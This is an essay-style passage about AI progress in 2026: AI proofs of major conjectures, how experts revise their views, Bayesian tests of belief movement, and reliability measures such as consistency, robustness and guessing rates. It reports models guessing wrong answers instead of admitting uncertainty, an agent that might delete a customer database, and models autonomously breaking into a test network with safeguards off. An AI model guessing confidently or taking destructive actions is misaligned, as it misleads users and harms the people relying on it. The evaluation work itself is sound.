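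The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) broke the news under a sarcastic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a disparaging name for language models that dates from 2021. Many people on social media missed the sarcasm and attacked him for belittling AI, so anyone judging experts' opinions by their titles would have counted one of the field's steadiest optimists as a sceptic.

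*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compared the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. Go commentators had to wait for the rest of the game to judge that move, but the Riemann proof came with Lean code, so mathematicians could accept it as correct before any of them understood it.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the similar-looking determinant. According to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The following evening OpenAI proved that the fastest way to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 steps.

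Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had doubted that, but he had never expected proving that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that the Riemann proof, then five days old, "already feels like last week's news". He had also almost forgotten Yupan Liu's AI-assisted paper on quantum interactive proofs, which had appeared only days before and would have been one of the top results of 2025. His opinion of AI had not fallen, but so much had happened that a result of that size no longer stood out. Excitement is therefore a poor measure of what experts think a system can do.

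### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Some people accept these results but still discount them because they think AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Many conjectures are claims about every object of a certain kind, so a proof has to cover all the objects, but a single exception is enough for a disproof. A machine might find that exception by trying many candidates without understanding much.

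The idea was reasonable in the summer of 2026. AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and in late July people announced within a week that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture were false. Even then, a counterexample was not necessarily easy or shallow, as Gowers's opinion of the unit distance paper shows.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the idea by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and recording which ones had been settled, and how. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. If anything, AI relied on counterexamples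 slightly less than people had.

Leech and colleagues reached almost the same figure for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The two counts overlap, because many of the autumn's results came from the October release. Ranking by mentions also favours famous problems, so djbinder's figures may not hold for obscure ones. Some of the credit belongs to people, since djbinder attributes the recent solutions to AI or to mathematicians with heavy AI help. Even with these caveats, the counts don't support the claim that AI *mainly* finds counterexamples, which would require a share well above half.

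### Which judgments lasted?

Most of the dismissals in this history were accurate descriptions of the systems of the day, or cautious forecasts that later turned out to be wrong. In September 2025, for example, Aaronson wrote in a post that Willison (2025) excerpted that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least not a correct and good one. That was a fair description of GPT-5, but it was out of date about eight months later.

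| Date | Judgment | When made | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Tao: o1 resembles a mediocre graduate student | Accurate | Out of date by early 2026 |
| March 2025 | Litt: AI probably won't write an Annals-level paper alone by 2030 | Defensible forecast | Litt conceded after 17 months |
| September 2025 | Aaronson: AI can't write a whole good paper | Accurate | Out of date by May 2026 |
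| October 2025 | Weil: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | False | AI solved some open ones from January 2026 |
| October 2025 | Sceptics: GPT-5 only searched the literature | True of those ten problems | No longer a fair summary of AI by January 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Sceptics: AI mainly finds counterexamples | False | Still false in December |

Weil's claim remains the clearest case of premature praise. He was describing what GPT-5 had already done, so later successes don't vindicate him, though he would have deserved credit for forecasting them. Litt made a similar distinction when he conceded. He still thought that many claims about AI in early 2025 had been badly overhyped, even though many of them had since come true.

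In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complained about people who respond to each new result by denying that they ever doubted it, then name something AI hasn't done yet as the real test. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted a solution to one of the Clay Millennium Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, as a reason to panic. He is right that someone who changes the test after every success can never lose the argument, but a new test can also be an honest correction. Litt had assumed that an Annals-level paper would show much broader ability, and he was right to say that it hadn't. Unlike the people Aaronson criticized, he also admitted what he had predicted and gave up the bet.

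In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make an objection that doesn't depend on how many theorems AI proves. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, 17.4 million lines of code are not a proof. Many mathematicians would say that the code settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why, and De Toffoli and Duede care mostly about why. Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper suggests that they have identified a real weakness in what AI has given mathematicians so far. But their objection would no longer apply if a person or an AI system turned the code into an argument that people could follow.

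## When should one result change an expert's mind?

One result can justify an expert in dropping a strong opinion of AI, because the systems improve fast enough to make a correct dismissal out of date within months. The size of a revision therefore doesn't show whether it was a mistake. A belief that keeps going up and down without the expert becoming more certain is a better warning sign. Two economists have turned this idea into a test, though few AI experts state their beliefs precisely enough for anyone to apply it.

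### A dismissal that expired

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had spent five months building the network, had followed many best practices in cyber defence, and had not deliberately planted a way in. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

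An expert who said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into a network like this would still be right, because the claim is about one model. A claim that AI in general couldn't do it would have been false by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

Some results justify a very large revision. An expert might give a 10% chance to the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network more often than not, and then see it succeed 12 times in a row. If the claim is false, the model succeeds in at most half of its runs, so the probability of 12 straight successes is at most 1 in 4,096. If the claim is true and the success rate is, for example, 90%, the probability is 28%. The likelihood ratio is then at least 1,157, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 129 to 1. That is a probability of about 99%, so an expert who moved only to 50% would have revised far too little.

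Even careful measurements of the pace of progress have needed correcting. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete, measured by the time human experts need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the older rate and 5.9 times as long at the newer one. Someone who relied on the November figure would soon have underestimated the models, even if their reasoning was sound.

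### A test for too much movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person's belief moves with how much their uncertainty falls. If *p* is the probability a person gives to a claim that will turn out to be true or false, movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero once the person is sure. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who applies Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

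The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to be more confident tomorrow, because that expectation would already be a reason to be more confident today. The average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, *q*, must therefore equal today's belief, *p*. Expected movement, the average of (*q* − *p*)², is then the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *q* − *q*², which comes to the same amount because *p* and the average of *q* cancel. Adding up the steps extends the result to any period. If the person eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so total movement should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting belief.

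Suppose an expert's belief in a claim goes from 0.8 to 0.3 and back, twice.

| Belief | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | – | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The expert has moved by a total of 1.0 and is as uncertain as at the start. A Bayesian who started at 0.8 and then learned the truth would move by only 0.16 on average. Since movement is never negative, that average means the Bayesian would move by 1.0 or more at most 16% of the time.

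For this pattern the limit is much lower. A Bayesian's belief is most likely to fall from 0.8 to 0.3 if the only alternative is a rise to 1. The average must stay at 0.8, so the fall has a probability of at most 0.2/0.7, or 29%. By the same reasoning, a climb from 0.3 to 0.8 has a probability of at most 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Two falls and two climbs of at least this size therefore have a probability of at most 1.1%.

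Even that is weak evidence against an expert who drew attention because of the swings, since a few perfect reasoners in a large field could show the same pattern. A single large change is even less suspicious. The expert who went from 10% to 99% after Zero Energy did nothing wrong, even though the movement was 0.79 and the starting uncertainty was only 0.09.

Too much movement in beliefs also doesn't show what the mistake was. In the worked example, the observer who judged an AI system by how hard tasks are for humans had beliefs that moved by 0.53 over three results, while his uncertainty fell by 0.08. His only possible mistake was in the success rates he assumed.

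Experts can also change their minds too little, for instance because they discount evidence against their first impression. We can't conclude this from one record of steady beliefs, because a Bayesian's beliefs can also barely move. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. While he makes none, a Bayesian observer's belief that he will win rises in tiny steps, and the sum of their squares is close to zero.

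### Why the claim needs a date

The test requires a claim whose meaning and truth stay fixed. "AI can do research mathematics" doesn't qualify, because its truth can change with each new model. Daniel Litt's bet came much closer to qualifying, because it specified a journal, a standard and a deadline.

It is harder to judge whether a forecast has moved too much when it gives a date, because an expected year has no fixed limits, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely for some Bayesian. An observer therefore also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. For a Bayesian, the expected sum of squared changes in the expected year equals the expected fall in the variance, a standard measure of how widely the forecast is spread.

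People who do give probabilities change them a little too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), an earlier version of the same paper, applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Imprecise answers could explain this only if they were implausibly imprecise. The excess was partly a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more assessments than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. About a third of the forecasters showed no excess. The volunteers earned money for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful.

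Nobody could run this test on Hofstadter or Chollet, who described their views in words. Most well-known people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do rarely revise them, according to a post on FutureSearch's blog. A 20% excess would also look nothing like a swing between awe and dismissal.

### Striking evidence and strong evidence

A result can be memorable without proving much. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) summarised experiments he ran with the psychologist Dale Griffin on the strength and weight of evidence. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is or what share of coin tosses land heads. Weight is how far the evidence can be trusted, based for example on the credibility of the letter's writer or the number of tosses. Griffin and Tversky found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight,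 so they are overconfident after a few extreme observations and underconfident after many moderate ones.

Suppose a system solves either 60% or 40% of a certain kind of task, and both rates are equally likely beforehand. Each success multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. Three successes in three tries raise the probability of the higher rate to 77%. So do 51 successes in 99 tries, a success rate of just over half. The likelihood ratio for 60 successes in 100 tries is nearly a thousand times as large as for three in three, even though the success rate is lower.

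*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002, a reprint of their 1992 paper) describes an experiment in which people predicted how they and someone they had just met would behave in a series of games that rewarded either cooperation or selfishness. They were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves. Like someone judging a new acquaintance, an expert who spends an evening with a new model has a vivid impression but little experience behind it. Feedback can reduce overconfidence. Physicians, lawyers and engineers were all overconfident, but the paper names weather forecasters as an exception to the general pattern because they quickly learn whether it rained.

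AI experts also have to decide whether the system itself has changed. Cade Massey and George Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this problem by showing people red and blue balls drawn one after another from a source that might switch to one with more blue balls. After each draw, participants estimated the chance that the source had switched. They overreacted when switches were rare and the two sources were similar, and underreacted when switches were common and the sources were very different. Massey and Wu attribute both errors to people focusing on the ball they have just seen and neglecting the process that produced it.

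The same blue ball can justify very different estimates of the probability that the source has switched. If the source has a 2% chance of switching before each draw, and a switch raises the share of blue balls from 40% to 60%, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch from 2% to only 3%. If the chance of switching is 20%, and a switch raises the share from 10% to 90%, the same ball raises the probability from 20% to 69%. Someone who reacts to the ball alone will give similar estimates in both cases, too high in the first and too low in the second.

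A foolish answer from a familiar chatbot resembles the first case, because the model has probably not changed since yesterday and good models give such answers as well as bad ones. A new model's perfect score on a test that its predecessor always failed resembles the second case. If experts react as Massey and Wu's participants did, they will overreact to the foolish answer and underreact to results like Zero Energy. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, so the pattern is not limited to experiments with coloured balls. Applying it to AI experts is still an extrapolation.

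### Reversal or drift?

Surveys of forecasters are the best available evidence on whether experts as a group have reversed their views of AI. In the largest series, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That 13-year shift is large, but it went in one direction, and the two surveys had different groups of respondents. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of all occupations, the 2023 date was 2116, so the wording of the question affected the forecast far more than the year's events did.

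The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of 264 AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

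These small rises hid larger changes in both directions. About 15% of participants moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level. Some of this may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer to a difficult question twice. Two rounds are too few to show a reversal, so the panel shows only an upward drift. It also gives median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives this century (2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters), but there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

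A few individual forecasters reversed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) charts people who had published at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier during 2023 and 2024. During 2025 several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, everyone on the chart who revised a forecast moved it earlier. People on the chart defined AGI differently, and the forecaster who drew it had to guess some of the ranges, so the direction of each revision is more reliable than its size.

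This is a real reversal, but moving a date by a few years is not a swing from awe to dismissal, and it is not necessarily irrational. The middle half of the median panel expert's forecast for AGI ran from 2039 to 2065, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 19 years and a variance of about 370. A three-year shift adds 9 (three squared) to movement, so someone that uncertain could make about forty such shifts, in any direction, before reaching the expected total. A forecaster with a narrower range has less room to move. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident, a combination of little movement and falling uncertainty that does not suggest an expert who swings.

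The panel also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Its members predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Checking a striking result

Before revising a general opinion, an expert can start by checking whether the result happens again. One success in one try is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of only 5%. Twelve successes in twelve independent tries imply a rate of at least 78% at the same level. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier range, but AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

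GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same network twelve times, so those runs can't show how far the result extends. A test on a second network would be better evidence of its general ability than a thirteenth run on the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of tasks. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. The improvement was therefore broad, but much less complete than Zero Energy alone would suggest. Both models also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which is another reason to distrust difficulty labels as a guide to what is hard for AI.

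The test conditions also matter. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All three conditions made success easier, so the result doesn't show that a customer could break into a real company with the public version. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected if that model had the same advantages. Results can also differ between versions of the same model. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that performed better and was the first to complete both of the ranges AISI had at the time.

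Finally, it matters who chose the task and when. AISI built Zero Energy before it knew how the models would do, and expected them to fail for longer than they did. Readers usually see a foolish answer on social media because someone picked it out. Suppose one model makes such errors once in 1,000 answers and another once in 100,000, and people ask each a million questions. The first will produce about 1,000 foolish answers and the second about 10. Someone will almost certainly post one from each, so a screenshot's existence has a likelihood ratio very close to 1 and hardly helps an expert tell the models apart, although one errs a hundred times as often. The same caution applies to a famous theorem if nobody reports how many other problems the system tried.

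### Performance and competence

A failure that survives these checks may still have more than one explanation. Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a difference in performance may come from limits unrelated to the ability being tested, and that a fair comparison gives both sides similar limits.

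The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating language models. An observer may blame a failure on a lack of ability when something else caused it, such as the ARC-AGI-3 harness that threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. An observer may also deny that a success is real because the model got there by a method people don't use. Kasparov came close to this when he was reassured to learn that Deep Blue had calculated its pawn offer.

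One objection is that this distinction can excuse any failure. Someone who believes in a model can always say that it had the ability but the prompt, settings or format got in the way. If no result could count against the model, its supposed competence would explain nothing.

The excuse that an obstacle hid a model's competence is worth considering only if it leads to a prediction that can fail. Its defender should name the obstacle and say how much the model will improve without it. Removing the obstacle must not give away part of the answer, as warning GPT-3 about nonsense questions did. The ARC-AGI-3 explanation meets this standard, but image tools did not close the gap on the photograph questions that GPT-6 Astra answered badly. A user who needs correct answers today may not care which explanation is right, because the model's answers are wrong either way.

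People who discount a success should meet the same standard. A sceptic may be right that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy only because nobody was defending the network. But before anyone tests the model against active defenders, that sceptic should give a probability that it will succeed.

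## How can uneven capability be measured more steadily?

Experts who judge an AI system by many tries on many tasks have less reason to change their minds after one success or one foolish error. Most of the measurements available by late 2026 are steady because they average results, for example across tries, wordings, tasks or whole tests. Each average hides the differences among the results it combines, so a reader needs several of these measurements to see how uneven a system is.

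### How many tries are enough?

The simplest measurement is the success rate on one task, but measuring it well takes more tries than most people expect. Suppose a system gets a task right in 20 out of 20 independent tries. A system that fails 14% of the time would still do this about one time in 20, since 0.86²⁰ is 0.049. At 95% confidence, the perfect record is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 14%. After *n* tries without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, and getting it down to 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

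Small failure rates matter in work with many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it gets ten steps right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get through all ten steps 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step, and a tester would need almost 600 straight successes to establish that rate. Real steps are rarely independent, and an agent that notices a mistake may repair it, so this calculation shows how errors can accumulate but doesn't reliably predict how often a system will succeed.

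More tries give a steadier estimate for one task only, so testers also need to vary the tasks.

### A profile and an index

Morris and colleagues build their jaggedness index from a system's scores on a whole set of tasks. For each task *i*, they take the system's score *x*ᵢ, subtract the human average *μ*ᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*ᵢ:

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ

A *z*-score of 2 means that the system is two standard deviations above the average person, and −1 means that it is one below. Because computers are so far ahead of people on some tasks that one such score would swamp the rest, Morris and colleagues clip every score at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, they count anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of that list:

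*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average clipped score. A system that leads or trails people by the same margin on every task has an index of 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models, using a school mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and the first set of ARC puzzles.

| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
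|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on both tasks, but it gained more on the puzzles, so the difference shrank and the index fell.

Two tasks are far too few to show that Google's models became smoother, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored −2 on a third task, its index would be 1.76 instead of 0.91. The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores compare them with competitors good enough to enter the contest, while the puzzle scores use a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would do better at mathematics and so look more jagged.

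Clipping can also hide unevenness as systems improve. Once a system reaches the ceiling on every task, all its clipped scores are 3 and its index is 0, which implies perfect evenness even if the system is just above the ceiling on one task and far above it on another. A falling index could therefore mean that a system has become more even or that more of its scores have reached the ceiling. Publishing the profile and the number of clipped scores beside the index would let readers tell which has happened.

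The index is steadier than an impression because it treats every task the same way, and anyone with the data can recompute it. However, it does not show which tasks are weak. It also does not measure reliability, because each *x*ᵢ is normally an average score.

### Right sixteen times out of sixteen

Humanity's First Exam measures what the index leaves out. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four, on skills such as counting objects, reading text in pictures and following simple rules. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, order or layout. The variants may have different answers, but a person would solve them the same way.

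Each model answered every question six times. For each question, Kelly and colleagues computed the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six were all correct. They then multiplied these chances across the family's four questions to get the chance that all 16 answers are correct. If a model gets five of its six answers to a question right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong one, so the chance for that question is one third. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family therefore has an average accuracy of 96% but scores only 33% on this measure.

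The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required every answer to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Each of the top five solved at least one question in every family, so low ability in the ordinary sense can't explain the drop in their scores.

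GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

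A user would have trouble guessing which questions a model always fails, because the four questions in a family are the same task to a person. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family, it usually erred on only one question and got the other three right on every try. Different models also tended to fail the same question, so it is evidently much harder for them than the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures.

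The test shows that these models are not perfectly consistent on easy tasks, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people. Four people tried each original question once, without a calculator or copy and paste, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the test. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. But people's mistakes may not be random, and nobody gave the four people the variants or asked them to repeat a question.

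The failure rates also don't describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they were using to write the test in mid-2026 got it wrong. The test therefore favors the kinds of questions models get wrong, although most of the 18 models came out later, so the questions weren't chosen to defeat them in particular. Scores depend on settings too. At a lower effort setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. More effort can apparently fix calculation errors but does little when a model misperceives a picture.

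### Reliability in agents

Answering a single question is simpler than an agent's work, which may take dozens of actions per task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA, which involves research on the web and in files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran each task five times and measured consistency with the formula introduced earlier. They then reworded the instructions, changed the data format, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

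They measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.75. Most models lost little accuracy when tools broke or formats changed, but many were still sensitive to rewording. This combination would be unusual in a person. A clerk who can work around a crashed database can usually also tell that "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" mean the same thing.

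To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They averaged the squared difference between this confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), then subtracted the average from 1. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.70 if it always claims to be certain and 0.79 if it always reports 70% confidence. Always reporting 70% makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user tell its successes from its failures. To score higher, it has to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Recent models had become better calibrated, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures.

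Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. These results only cover models up to mid-2026. They also come from just two benchmarks, one of which had only 26 usable tasks, with one agent setup for each.

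Five runs per task are also few for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0. In five runs it can't succeed exactly half the time, and the formula gives it an average score of 0.2. With 20 runs, the average would be 0.05. This error affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models with the same number of runs.

The researchers count safety as part of reliability but leave it out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and deletes a customer database on the hundredth would still look good in an average. They recommend treating safety as a minimum requirement instead. To score it, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the harm when it does, then subtract the result from 1.

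### Guessing instead of declining

An agent's confidence matters because users can work around a weakness that the system admits. Models differ enormously in whether they admit not knowing a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate", or guessing rate, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

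Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 24 and declines the other 16. Its guessing rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 24 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, although only 24% of all its responses were wrong. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate of 0% but be useless.

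Tests have given developers little reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that a model gains by attempting every question if a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. AA-Omniscience therefore also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would suit a user who wants as many right answers as possible, but Carbon would probably be safer for someone who can't check them.

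A model's overall rank is a poor guide to how much it guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but had a guessing rate of 59%. Gemini 4 Argon ranked well below GPT-6.2 Astra and had a rate of 4%. The table lists these figures beside Humanity's First Exam results for four models that took both tests.

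| Model | Overall index (Artificial Analysis) | Guessing rate (Artificial Analysis) | All 16 answers right (Kelly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% | 76.6% |

Among these four, the more reliable a model was on easy questions, the more it guessed on hard ones. Four models from two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the testers ran the OpenAI models at slightly different effort settings. But the table does show that "reliable" can refer to two abilities, answering easy questions correctly and not guessing on hard ones, and that a model can be good at the first without being good at the second. A person who never gets simple questions wrong usually also knows when to say "I don't know", and a user who assumes the same of GPT-6.2 Astra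 will believe too many of its answers.

Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm then revised the questions before testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model's 59% is not strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51%.

### Can one number summarise a system?

The overall index in the table is a weighted average of nine tests, and its weights are a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the total each. Avoiding guesses counts for 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, its index would rise by less than three points, though some users would find it much better.

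Changing the tests in an index can also change how models rank. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53. Four weeks later, the firm released a new version of the index with several new or revised tests, and Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. Someone who followed only the headlines might have thought Google had fallen behind in October.

A more principled method estimates the difficulty of each test from the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Few models have taken the same tests, because old tests become too easy and testers stop using them. The method links tests through the models they have in common. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts that the model's score on the test will be

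1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The formula has the same form as the one used for chess ratings, with tests in place of opposing players.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and 50% on a new one, and model B has taken only the new test and scores 73%. With a slope of 1, A's results place the new test 1.39 units above the old one in difficulty. B's score puts it 1 unit above the new test, so it is 2.39 units above the old one. The formula predicts that B would score about 92% on the old test. With hundreds of scores, errors in individual results partly cancel out, so the combined scale can follow progress over years even as tests are replaced.

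This is the same ability model, but it bases the difficulty of tests on AI systems' own results instead of projecting human difficulty onto them. A test that people find trivial can be hard on this scale.

Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index and also computes separate versions for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer choosing by overall score would therefore have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

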